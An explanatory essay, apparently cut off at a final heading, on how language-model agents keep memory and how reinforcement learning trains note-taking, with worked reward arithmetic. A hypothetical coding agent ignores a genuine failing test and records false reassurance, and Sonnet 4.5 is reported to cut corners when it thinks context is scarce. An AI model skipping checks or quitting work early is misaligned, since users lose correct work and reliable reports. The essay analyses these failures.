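# Training language models to use memory: does it make memory-laden contexts familiar, or only the format?

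## Agent memory and training distributions

Agent memory is text that a language-model agent writes during one stretch of work and reads during a later one. A language model takes in text and produces more text, and an agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools (programs that open files, search the web or run code) and reading their results. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop.

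A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed after release. Anything an agent needs to know about its current job must therefore be in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Developers measure that text in tokens, word fragments that average about four characters in English. When a job outgrows the window or a user closes the session, the text is lost unless something carries it over. From here on, memory means text that stays outside the current context window, or passes into a new one, and that the agent can read later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), calls this token-level memory and distinguishes it from information in a model's weights or hidden internal states. The discussion below covers only token-level memory.

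### How a context comes together

At each step, a program around the model assembles the text the model reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes this process for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using representative token counts rather than measurements from a real session. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, takes 4,200 tokens, and the agent's notes from earlier sessions take 680. Details of the machine, lists of available tools and skills, and two files of instructions from the user bring the total to about 7,850. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45. As the agent works, the context grows by 2,400 tokens for the first source file it opens, 1,100 for the next, and 1,200 for the output of a test run. By the time the agent edits any code, the request is a tiny part of what the model reads.

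Hu and colleagues put the same loop into symbols. Let M_t be everything in memory at step t, o_t what the agent observes (including the recent history it can still see), and Q the task. The agent retrieves a part m_t of the memory and chooses an action a_t:

m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)

a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q)

R is the retrieval rule and π the agent's rule for acting. Work also produces new material φ_t, such as tool outputs or partial plans. One operator, F, selects what is worth storing, and another, E, merges it with what is already there:

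M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, φ_t))

Memory appears on both sides of the preceding equation. Each version is built from the previous one, and φ_t depends on actions the agent took after reading that previous version. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this cycle as a loop of writing, managing and reading.

### Summaries, stores and files

The simplest form of memory is a running summary. Compaction replaces a long interaction history with a summary so that work can continue in a fresh context. On Anthropic's platform, the default trigger is 150,000 tokens, according to the developer tutorial *Context engineering* (He, 2026). Each compaction summarizes the whole transcript, including any earlier summary, so after several rounds the agent works from a summary of summaries. Compaction also loses detail by design. In Anthropic's Claude Code walkthrough, the summary is 12 percent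 of the size of the conversation it replaces. The program then reloads some text from disk. Anthropic lists the project's main instruction file and up to five files that the agent has read or edited, though any of those five above 5,000 tokens returns only as a file path.

With a store of entries, by contrast, the agent or a program acting for it saves many separate items and later searches for the few that are relevant. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a builder-run coding project that keeps documents, transcripts and the history of code changes in a single database file and searches it both by keyword and by similarity of meaning.

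Ordinary files are the third form, and developers of coding agents describe them in the most detail. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename files in one directory, and the platform adds a standing instruction to look there before doing anything else. The model decides when to write to these files, whereas a token count triggers compaction. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature that, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, carries preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls from earlier conversations into later ones.

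*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, lists five that have no persistent memory and treat each task as independent. Several of them load instructions that a user has written, but the taxonomy does not count those as memory because the agent never writes or updates them. That distinction is useful here because the hard questions about training concern text that the agent itself produced.

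### One coding agent, three months apart

Suppose a team uses a coding agent to work on an online shop's payment service. The team and its notes are invented, but the memory system is Claude Code's, as Anthropic documents it. Each project has a memory directory containing an index file called MEMORY.md and a separate topic file for each memory. At the start of a session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less. The agent opens topic files when it needs them.

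On the first day the directory is empty. The agent reads its standing instructions, the team's short file of house rules, and a report that some customers pay twice when they reload a page. It has to explore the code to find anything.

Three months later the same agent gets a similar report. The index is now 140 lines long. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of notes that Claude saves for itself, and the directory has all four: a note about the user (the lead engineer likes small changes), feedback (a correction about how to handle a failing refund test), a note about the project (no releases before the end of the quarter) and a reference (where the team tracks its bugs).

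| Part of the context | First day | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Standard text | The same text, apart from product updates |
| The team's own instructions | A short file | A longer file, still the work of people |
| Memory index | Nothing | 140 lines, present from the first step |
| Topic files | None | Dozens, open to the agent on demand |
| Task | A bug report | A bug report of the same kind |
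| Source code | Matches what the team describes | Has moved on from what some notes describe |

So the instructions and the task barely change, and nearly all the difference lies in the memory and how well it fits the code. An index at the 25-kilobyte limit is roughly 6,000 tokens, longer than the 4,200-token system prompt in Anthropic's walkthrough. A context like the later one is memory-laden, meaning that it contains notes, summaries or files accumulated during earlier work.

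Inherited notes can make a large difference to an agent's work. In *Stratum*, Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) had fresh agents look for the file that caused each of eight real bugs. Agents with notes from an earlier session found it in 21 of 24 trials, against 6 of 24 for agents that could only search the code, and used less than a quarter as many tokens at the median. Eight bugs is a small sample, and the notes came from earlier investigations of those same bugs, which is close to the best case for memory. However, a different model had written the notes. Much the same can happen to the payment team if its supplier releases a new model within the three months, because the new model would start from its predecessor's notes.

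Notes can also become wrong over time, as in the case of the correction about the refund test. In the second week, an engineer tells the agent to ignore failures of that test until the team has moved to a new test server, and the agent records this. In the sixth week, the index nears its size limit, and Claude Code reminds the agent to merge and shorten entries. The agent shortens the note to "refund tests unreliable, ignore failures". The team moves to the new server in week eight, but nobody updates the note. In week ten, the refund test fails because of a real fault. The agent ignores the failure and adds a line saying that ignoring refund failures has caused no trouble so far. The directory now contains a rule that no engineer gave, along with apparent evidence for it.

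*MemTrace* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Changes to a code repository can invalidate an agent's earlier records, so the paper's system checks those records against the current code before the agent reuses them. This check might catch a renamed file, but it is less clear that it would catch a record that left out an "until" condition.

### What training adjusts

The rule π in the equations above is the policy: the model seen as a rule that gives probabilities of actions for each context. (Hu and colleagues write it as if it returned one definite action. Models usually sample from several possible continuations, so probabilities are the more exact description.)

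An episode, or rollout, is one complete training attempt at a task. For a coding agent, it might begin with a copy of a repository and a bug report, and end when the agent submits a change. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, such as 1 if a hidden set of tests passes and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning runs many episodes and adjusts the model's weights so that actions that tended to come before high rewards become more likely in the contexts where the agent took them. Memory training applies reinforcement learning, or sometimes imitation of good examples, to tasks where the agent must write, revise or reuse memory to do well.

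Training contexts come partly from the developer, who picks the tasks, the tools and any memory the agent starts with. The rest comes from the policy, because each command it runs and each note it writes becomes part of what it reads later. A note is an action when the agent writes it and part of the context when the agent reads it back, which may happen in another episode or not during training at all.

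### What "in distribution" means

A context is "in distribution", roughly, if it resembles what the model was trained on. But the phrase can mean at least three things, and people tend to switch between them when arguing about memory.

On the strictest reading, a context is in distribution only if the model saw that exact text in training. Even on the first day, Claude Code puts the working directory and the latest code changes into the context, and that combination is unlikely to have occurred before. By this standard, agents would almost always be out of distribution, with or without memory, so the term would be useless.

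A much looser reading requires only shared support, meaning that P(c) > 0, where P(c) is the probability that some step of training presents context c. Self-written notes almost always meet this condition. Unless the developer cuts off improbable tokens, a model gives every token some chance at each point, and so gives some chance to every file it could write. But training consists of a finite number of episodes, and a file with a chance of one in 10^50 will not turn up in any of them. Shared support can therefore hold even when training provides no evidence about what the agent will do.

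The useful reading of "in distribution" lies in between. A context is in distribution if it resembles the training contexts closely enough, in the features that drive behaviour, for training to be evidence about how the model will behave there. Suppose an agent's decision to open a topic file depends on whether there is an index with an entry that matches the task. New names in the index then don't affect the decision, and training on other indexes is good evidence. But if the agent's decision to ignore a failing test depends on the exact wording of a note, training on other notes may be poor evidence, even though the files look alike to a person. Coverage is the extent to which training contexts include the contexts met in deployment, or resemble them in the features that drive behaviour.

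Under this definition, whether a context is in distribution depends on the behaviour in question. The same context can be in distribution for opening files and out of distribution for deciding which tests to trust. It is also a matter of degree. A related point applies to length. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, training data typically contains more short sequences than long ones, and performance declines gradually as contexts get longer. The biggest difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features that drive a large model's behaviour, so finding out whether a difference between two contexts matters requires an experiment that changes one thing and observes what the agent does. An agent can also behave badly in a context that its training covered. If training rewarded agents that trusted every note, the agent will trust every note in a familiar context.

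### Interface, content and history

Since memory is most of what separates the two contexts of the payment team's agent, it helps to take it apart.

The memory interface is the format of memory use, meaning the tools, file layout, templates and triggers by which an agent writes and reads memory. The payment team's interface consists of MEMORY.md, the topic files, the 200-line limit and the reminder to shorten. Copying every note into a searchable database would change the interface but leave the notes the same. An interface can also change without the team moving its notes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things that Claude saves. According to a later version, Claude saves the four kinds of notes described above and skips architecture and debugging fixes because it can derive them from the code. A directory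 from June may well contain kinds of notes that the current agent would not write.

Memory content is what the stored text says. Two teams can use the same interface but have notes with nothing in common. For example, one team's notes might say to ignore refund failures, while the other's say to stop all work when a refund test fails.

Memory history is the chain of updates, each influenced by earlier ones, that produced the present memory. It is the least obvious of the three because the agent reads only the current text, not the history itself. If an engineer retyped the payment team's directory word for word, with the same dates, the model would behave just as it does with the original. History matters because it determines which contents arise and in what combinations. A trainer can easily write a thousand memory files that contain an outdated note. It takes more foresight to write one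 in which a cleanup in week six dropped a condition and a later session endorsed the result. Real projects can accumulate long chains of updates. *Memory as Infrastructure* describes a coding project that, by its builders' account, reached 633,446 lines of code over months of work, with an index, running ledgers and standing rules that the agent helped to build and operates every day.

The format of a memory, the kinds of notes in it, and the number of times it has been updated can each be familiar or unfamiliar to an agent independently of the other two. An agent may have used MEMORY.md in a million episodes without ever seeing a note that would lead it to skip a test. It may have learned to treat stale notes with care in one file format but fail to do so when the notes are in a database. Or training may have covered the format and every kind of note its designers thought of, but only in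 memories that had been updated two or three times, rather than two hundred.

A rising score on memory tasks is not enough to determine which of the three memory training makes familiar: the interface, the content or the history. An agent can raise its score by learning the format, by learning how to judge the content of notes, or both.

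## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to keep notes

Teaching a model to keep notes by example requires good notes for it to imitate. Good notes are hard to identify because whether a line belongs in memory depends on what the agent will need later, which nobody knows when the agent writes it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the later work instead of the notes. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that labeling every memory operation by hand is impractical, whereas a program can check the final answer to a question. Three other projects from 2025 take the same approach. The four differ mainly in the kind of memory the model keeps and in whether the model that writes the memory also has to use it.

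### The training loop

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, lay out the loop most explicitly. The trainer cuts a long text, such as a conversation or a book chapter, into chunks c_1, c_2, ..., c_n. The memory M_0 starts out empty. At step t the agent reads chunk c_t together with the current memory M_{t−1}, and produces an action a_t, which is a list of write operations: insert this entry, change that one, delete another. A program then carries them out:

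M_t = T(M_{t−1}, a_t)

T is ordinary software that edits the memory, and training doesn't change it. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, separate operators select what to store and merge it with the old memory. Here the policy selects what to store when it chooses a_t.

The agent then moves on to the next chunk and keeps only what it wrote down about the previous one. After the last chunk, the trainer asks questions about the whole text. A model answers them using only the memory M_n, and the reward is the share of correct answers. Suppose the second of ten chunks mentions where a film director lives, and the trainer asks for that place. The agent earns the reward only if it wrote the place down at step 2 and kept it through eight further updates.

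The training loop doesn't teach a model to keep notes if the model can find the answer another way. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the training questions that their starting model could already answer without the accompanying text, which were about half of the 80,000 they processed.

### Why credit for a note is hard to assign

The reward is a single number, and it arrives after many writes. A correct answer doesn't reveal which of them helped.

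Yu and colleagues print a run that shows the difficulty. The agent has to find the New York city where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk has nothing about the film, but it mentions Ghost, a Swedish production team that works in New York City, and the agent writes this down in case it matters. The third chunk names the director, Adriana Trigiani, and places her in Greenwich Village. The agent adds both facts and later answers correctly. The note about Ghost is still in memory at the end, although it contributed nothing to the answer. If this run had been a training episode, the reward would have been 1, and the training rule would have reinforced writing the useless note as much as writing the useful one.

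To see why training can succeed anyway, it helps to know what the rule does. For each action, reinforcement learning needs an estimate of how much better or worse things went than usual, which researchers call the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an episode and compares what happened with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, does without the second network. The trainer runs the same task several times with the current policy and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

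A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The trainer then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. Both methods limit the size of each step. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The quantity to maximize is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

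where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, for instance, making a good token more than 20 percent likelier brings no further gain, so one lucky episode can't pull the policy far.

Yu and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, with 16 attempts per question. If 4 of the 16 attempts end in the right answer, the group mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every memory update within an attempt receives the same value. This episode therefore reinforces the note about Ghost, but over thousands of episodes, notes of that kind appear about as often in failures as in successes, and the positive and negative updates roughly cancel. Notes like the one about Trigiani appear mostly in successes, so training favors them on average. This signal is weak, and it gets weaker as episodes grow longer because each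 write shares its credit with more other writes.

The reward a note receives also depends on other notes and on the model that reads it. A later rewrite can erase a good note, which then shares the penalty if the model answers wrongly. A correct note may not help if the search step fails to find it or the answering model misreads it. And a note that isn't relevant to any question still receives whatever reward the other notes produce.

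Another limit, which more episodes can't fix, is that a reward reflects only what happens before the episode ends. The payment team's shortened note about the refund test, for example, did no harm until week ten. Any episode that ended in week seven would have rewarded the shorter note, since it took less space and worked just as well.

### One bounded memory, rewritten at every step

In the simplest design, the agent keeps one block of text and rewrites it at each step. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in this direction by merging the notes with the agent's reasoning. Its agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. On each turn it writes an "internal state", a passage containing the facts found so far and thoughts about what to do next, and then either searches or answers. Once the agent has written a new state, the program deletes the older material, so the context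 never holds more than two states, two searches and one set of search results, however long the task.

Ordinary question sets rarely need more than two searches, which is too few to make an agent manage its memory. Zhou and colleagues made the tasks longer by joining questions together, and trained on pairs. The agent got one point for each answer that exactly matched the reference. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the program keeps deleting text, the training update had to evaluate each token using only what the agent could see when it wrote that token. So they joined all the turns of an episode into one sequence and, for each token, masked out the text that had already been deleted.

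The reward did not depend on the form of the notes. When Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for failing to use the required tags, the agent learned faster but ended up with fewer correct answers (0.466 per pair, against 0.709 without the penalty). A possible reason appears in their log of the main training run, where the agent began to search less around step 150 while its reward kept rising, apparently because each search was another chance to make a formatting error. It spent about 50 steps producing well-formed answers from too little information before the number of searches rose again. A model can evidently learn the format of memory use some time before it learns to use memory well.

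The main claim for MEM1 is that training on tasks with two questions carries over to tasks with as many as sixteen. The numbers below come from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation of examples produced by GPT-4o. The percentages are calculated by dividing those numbers.

| Questions in the task | Correct answers, reinforcement learning | Share correct | Correct answers, imitation |
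|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 41% | 0.300 |
| 2 (as in training) | 0.709 | 35% | 0.433 |
| 4 | 1.120 | 28% | 0.626 |
| 8 | 1.870 | 23% | 0.027 |
| 16 | 1.900 | 12% | 0.000 |

In their main results the figure for sixteen questions is 1.97 rather than 1.90. Either way, the total hardly rises between eight questions and sixteen, so the share of correct answers falls by about half. Zhou and colleagues' headline result is that MEM1 does 3.5 times as well on sixteen questions as Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice its size that keeps everything in context. This is accurate, but much of the gap comes from the larger model's drop from 1.55 correct answers out of eight to 0.567 out of sixteen. The saving in space is less ambiguous, since MEM1's largest context grew only from about 640 tokens on two questions to 1,040 on sixteen, roughly a quarter of what the larger model used.

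The skill extends beyond its training range, and much further than it did with imitation, but it weakens as the number of questions grows. Memory may not be the cause. The agent can search for only one question at a time, and Zhou and colleagues capped the longer tasks at 20 turns, which leaves little more than one search per question with sixteen questions. The average running time was also nearly the same for eight questions (8.68 seconds) and sixteen (8.70), so the agent probably did no more work on the longer task.

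MemAgent applies the same idea to reading. The agent reads a long text in chunks of 5,000 tokens, and after each chunk it replaces its memory with a new version of at most 1,024 tokens. The question stays in context throughout, so the agent can look for relevant information. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the memory alone.

Yu and colleagues built their training texts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In each text, they hid the relevant articles among others from the same collection, for a total of about 200. The first stage used 32,768 texts of around 28,000 tokens, which works out to six memory updates each. The second stage used 2,560 texts, some from a harder set of document questions, of up to 60,000 tokens, or 12 updates.

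They then tested on texts of up to 3.5 million tokens, made in the same way from as many as 6,400 articles. The longest texts required about 700 updates. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 80.47 percent on the shortest texts (7,000 tokens) and 71.09 percent on the longest, while the 7-billion version went from 81.25 to 71.88. Yu and colleagues claim a loss of less than 10 percent. This is correct if they mean percentage points and start from the shortest texts, since both versions lost 9.4 points. As a fraction of the starting score, the loss is nearer 12 percent. Measured from the 56,000-token test, the closest to the upper end of training, the larger version lost 12.5 points. In their introduction, they also claim no performance drop, which their own results contradict. However, each score is based on 128 questions, so the decline from the shortest texts to the longest amounts to about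 a dozen more mistakes over a 500-fold increase in length. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B, reading texts whole, scored only 2.34 percent at 896,000 tokens.

Training accounts for much of this. When Yu and colleagues put the untrained model through the same chunk-by-chunk procedure, it did better than with ordinary reading but still lost a lot of accuracy as the texts grew longer. On five other sets of questions, including questions about novels, the procedure without training helped little or lowered scores, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2, compared with 34.7 for the plain model.

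MemAgent degrades far less than MEM1 outside its training range, most likely because its test lengthens the history without changing the kind or amount of content in the context at each update. At the 700th update, the context looks much as it did at the seventh, with one question, one chunk and a short memory that has to hold a few facts. In MEM1's test, the state has to keep track of eight times as many questions as it ever did in training.

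But long histories bring up situations that short ones rarely contain. Yu and colleagues describe a failure on a question about where a software engineer's former employer has its headquarters. By update 60, the agent's memory had filled up with irrelevant notes. The agent found the first fact it needed at update 289, and at the next update it added the fact to the end of the memory, where the length limit cut it off. At update 317, the agent condensed its notes, which made room for the second fact at update 433, but the first was already gone, so the agent answered incorrectly. An agent that never makes more than a dozen updates in training has few chances to learn to clear space before it runs out.

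### Editing a list of entries

An agent that rewrites its whole memory at every step can lose or alter any old note. A list of separate entries is safer, because an old entry stays as it is unless the agent changes it. In Memory-R1, a model that Yan and colleagues call the memory manager chooses one of four operations for each new piece of information: add an entry, update one, delete one, or do nothing.

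One example of the choice is a conversation in which a man called Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and, in a later session, another named Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as contradicting the first, so it deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. After training, the manager updated the existing entry to mention both dogs, and the system could answer a question about how many dogs Andrew has.

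The training set contains only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people that average about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens. For each training example, the manager receives a partly built memory and a single new turn of conversation. It chooses an operation, the program applies it, and a separate answering model with fixed weights tries to answer a question from the updated memory. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly. Only one turn's worth of editing lies between the old memory and the reward, so credit is much easier to assign. But no later decision in the example builds on the manager's edit, so training gives no direct signal about how edits accumulate.

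Yan and colleagues train the answering model separately from the model that keeps the notes, because training both at once on such sparse rewards would be unstable. They list this separate training as a limitation. The answering model receives 60 entries retrieved by a search, selects the relevant ones, and answers the question.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Memory-R1 scored 62.74 on 1,307 held-out LoCoMo questions and Mem0 scored 45.68, as judged by another language model. Mem0 is an earlier system that uses the same four operations but relies on instructions alone. Yan and colleagues also report two measures of word overlap, but they swap the labels in parts of the paper, so the judge's score is safer to quote. The gains carried over to two other conversation benchmarks without further training.

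Two comparisons in Memory-R1 make its result weaker evidence for learned note-writing. When an untrained answering model replaced the trained one, the judge's score fell from 62.74 to 47.82, only slightly above Mem0, so much of the improvement seems to come from reading memory well. The same system scored 58.76 when trained to imitate examples from GPT-5. With a Qwen model instead of Llama, imitation scored 61.13 and reinforcement learning 61.51, practically a tie. MEM1's imitation-trained model also did passably on tasks of up to four questions and collapsed only on longer ones, so the advantage of reinforcement learning may lie mostly outside the range of the training examples. Memory-R1's test used conversations similar to those in training, so it would not show that advantage.

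### Three stores and a four-part reward

Mem-α has the richest memory of the four systems. Its core memory is a single summary of at most 512 tokens, which is always in view and which the agent can only rewrite as a whole. Its semantic memory is a list of facts, and its episodic memory is a list of timestamped events. The agent can insert, update or delete entries in both lists. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes the memory. Once it has processed the last chunk, a keyword search picks out entries for each question, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, answers. Training improves only the writing and leaves the search and the answering model unchanged.

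With three stores and several operations for each, a reward for correct answers alone gives little guidance about where a note should go. Wang and colleagues add three further terms:

r_t = r1 + r2 + βr3 + γr4

Here r1 is the share of questions that the answering model gets right, and r2 is the share of write operations at step t that run without error. The third term, r3 = 1 − (length of the memory / length of the text), rewards compression. A language model provides r4 by judging whether each new entry suits its store, for instance whether an event has a time attached and whether the core memory holds a real summary rather than a placeholder.

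Take a 20,000-token text and an agent whose memory of it is 8,000 tokens long, so that r3 is 0.6. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, every operation at this step ran, and nine in ten entries passed the judge. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1,

r_t = 0.8 + 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.92

Wang and colleagues say γ was 1 in the main experiment, which would make the total 2.73, but they give it as 0.1 in the experiments where they vary the weights. They probably used 0.1, since the row for that value has the same score as their main result.

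GRPO turns this reward into an advantage. Wang and colleagues run eight attempts at each text. If the group's mean reward is 1.77 and its standard deviation is 0.15, a step with a reward of 1.92 has an advantage of (1.92 − 1.77) / 0.15 = 1, and training makes the writes in that step more likely.

In the example, the format term r2 makes up more than half the total. But once every attempt writes its operations correctly, r2 adds 1 to each total, and subtracting the mean cancels it. The remaining differences come mostly from r1.

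The sum also shows that the credit problem is only partly solved. Because r1 and r3 depend on the finished memory, every step in an attempt shares them, and only r2 and r4 distinguish one step from another. If the judge rejected half the entries at some other step of the same attempt, that step would still receive 1.88, which is 0.04 less. And according to the prompts that Wang and colleagues print, the judge checks the kind of entry but isn't asked to compare it with the source, so a false note with a proper date could pass.

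The additional terms still matter. With γ at zero, the average test score fell from 0.592 to 0.445. Raising β to 0.2 rewarded brevity too much. On a task where the agent has to store labelled examples of user requests so that the answering model can sort new requests into 68 types, the memory shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and the score dropped from 0.658 to 0.176.

Wang and colleagues assembled 4,139 training texts but had enough computing power to train on only 562, each at most 30,000 tokens long. Training took three days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. They tested the model on MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that take in information piece by piece, with texts of up to 474,000 tokens.

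| Method | Average score | Average memory in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mem-α | 0.592 | 129,000 |
| Keyword search over the original text, top two chunks | 0.502 | 207,000 |
| Last part of the text kept in context | 0.461 | 33,000 |
| MemAgent | 0.198 | 920 |
| MEM1 | 0.071 | 210 |

The low scores for MemAgent and MEM1 come from Wang and colleagues, who ran both systems themselves. Both systems have memories far too small for tasks that may ask a hundred questions about one text. Wang and colleagues also gave each system a description of the task while it read and asked the questions afterwards, whereas MemAgent had learned to take notes with the question in view. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the two original training runs worked, though they show that the resulting skills transfer poorly to a different setup.

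The comparison with plain search is fairer, but Mem-α's lead there is smaller than the reported averages suggest. Wang and colleagues' nine individual scores for search average 0.532, not the reported 0.502. For two of the nine tests, the training material also included texts adapted from the benchmark's own datasets. Without those two tests, Mem-α averages 0.558 and search 0.492. On the longest text, Mem-α scores an impressive 0.680 against 0.450 for search, but that result comes from a hundred questions about one text, and therefore from a single memory.

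In some tests the agent barely condensed anything. For the user requests, its memory came to 142,000 tokens, longer than the 134,000 tokens it had read. Copying everything is a sensible way to store labelled examples, but it takes little judgement about what matters. On whole novels, the agent kept about a tenth of the text, and its summaries scored higher than search, though both scores were low (0.129 and 0.065).

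The value of the training itself is easier to establish because the interface was the same before and after. On texts like those in training, Qwen3-4B with the same three stores averaged 0.39 before training and above 0.6 after, while the stronger GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.517. Some of the gain may come from fewer failed operations, but the trained agent also recorded facts that the untrained one had left out or merged into a single vague line.

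Mem-α's training leaves out one of MemoryAgentBench's four categories, conflicting information, in which the agent must revise or remove an entry because new evidence contradicts it. Wang and colleagues say they left it out because the available test material was mostly artificial. That is a defensible choice for a benchmark study, but the payment team's agent lacked this skill when its note about the refund test became outdated.

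### The memories that appeared in training

None of the four systems trained on anything like what the payment team's directory held after three months. Three began each episode with an empty memory. Memory-R1 began with a partly filled one, but it was updated only once per example. The longest episodes had around two dozen updates.

The systems also differ in what the trained model did with the memory. In MEM1 and MemAgent, the model that wrote the notes had to rely on them, so the reward covered both writing and use. Mem-α's agent read its memory only to decide what to write next. Memory-R1 trained a model to use memory that a different model had written. In all four, using the memory meant answering a question, choosing a search or buying a product in a simulated shop. Later projects have applied this training loop to compaction summaries and memory files, which are closer to what coding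 agents use.

| | Memory at the start | Length of training material | Updates per episode | Domains | Did the trained model act on the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | Empty | Two questions per task | Up to 6 for questions | Questions about Wikipedia; a separate version for a simulated online shop | Yes: it searched, clicked and answered |
| MemAgent | Empty | About 28,000 tokens, later up to 60,000 | About 6, later up to 12 | Questions about Wikipedia articles and other long documents | Yes, but only to answer the question |
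| Memory-R1 | Partly built | One new turn from a conversation of about 26,000 tokens | One turn's worth | Everyday conversations | The manager only wrote; a separately trained model answered |
| Mem-α | Empty | Up to 30,000 tokens | About 8 to 23 on average, depending on the dataset | Documents, conversations, labelled examples and book chapters, with no tasks on conflicting information | No: it only wrote, and a frozen model answered |

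## What developers disclose about memory training in deployed models

Companies that sell agents disclose much less about their training than the MemAgent and Mem-α papers do. Most of what these companies publish describes product features, and a company can add memory to a product without training the model to use it.

Anthropic released its memory tool in September 2025 together with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and context editing, a feature that deletes old tool calls and their results as the context window fills up. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on an internal set of search tasks, agents with both features did 39 percent better than agents with neither, and agents with context editing alone did 29 percent better. It also reports that, in a separate 100-turn web-search test, context editing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks on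 which they would otherwise have run out of context.

Most of the 39 percent therefore seems to come from deleting text. If both percentages refer to the same baseline, adding the memory tool raised the score by about 8 percent over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). The figures compare setups with and without the features, so they give no information about training. The tool's availability on a model doesn't show that the model was trained to use it either, because Anthropic also offered it on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, whose version numbers date them to May 2025, four months before the tool came out. Anthropic may have trained those models on something similar, but some of the behaviour comes from instructions. When a developer turns the tool on, the platform adds instructions to keep the memory folder up to date and organized, and to avoid creating unnecessary files.

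### Training Claude to track its remaining space

Anthropic's clearest statement about training came a month later, in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. As models became more capable, their reinforcement learning episodes more often reached the limit of the context window, which was 200,000 tokens at release. Anthropic therefore "trained the model to be explicitly context-aware", giving it precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was close and to keep working when it was far. Anthropic found that this, along with other measures, reduced "laziness", which meant giving up early, answering incompletely or cutting corners.

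Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, from October 2025, makes the same claim for Sonnet 4.5. It explains that the platform inserts the total token budget at the start of a conversation and an updated count after each tool call, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Training a model to use these counts covers one part of the memory interface. An agent that knows it has 10,000 tokens left can tell that it should save its notes soon, but the count doesn't help it decide what to write in them.

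In early 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* described how Claude learned to use the count. The late-2026 version no longer includes that description, and only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the count. Developers can set an explicit task budget on some newer models, and Anthropic now recommends compaction as the main way to handle long conversations. So the training that Anthropic described most clearly concerned a signal that its newer models don't receive. Its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, is much more general. It describes pretraining on large datasets followed by "substantial post-training" to make the model an effective assistant that follows the values in the company's constitution for Claude.

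### What Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gives more detail about how Sonnet 4.5 takes notes. It comes from Cognition, an outside company that had to rework its coding agent, Devin, for the new model. Without prompting, the model wrote notes to files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, more often near the end of its context window. It didn't use CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where coding agents conventionally look for standing instructions, so a later session might have to search for the notes.

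Cognition considered removing some of its own memory management and letting the model take over. When it relied on the model's notes alone, performance fell and the agent lacked specific knowledge it needed. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. In some cases the agent used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Cognition thought better prompting would probably improve the notes, but concluded that reinforcement learning had not yet made them reliable.

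Cognition's observations are informal, include no figures, and compare the notes with a memory system the company had built and tuned itself. Cognition infers that Anthropic trained the model to store information outside its context. This is plausible, but the model may instead have learned to write summaries for users. Cognition says the notes were for the user as well as the model, and users tend to like a written summary at the end of a job. Training that rewarded such summaries would produce the same files even if no later session in training read them. It would also explain why the notes were poor as memory, since a user who has just watched the work needs less detail than an agent starting over.

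The model's behavior also depended on its estimate of the remaining space. When it estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt helped. Cognition found a simpler fix: it enabled the million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. According to Anthropic's documentation, the platform would have reported a budget of one million tokens, so an agent at Cognition's cap would have seen four-fifths of it unused. This is close to an experiment that changes only one thing about the context, and it suggests that the stated budget affects when the model takes shortcuts more than the real one does. Cognition also reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise numbers.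 That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a model trained to use an exact count.

### OpenAI's training across context windows

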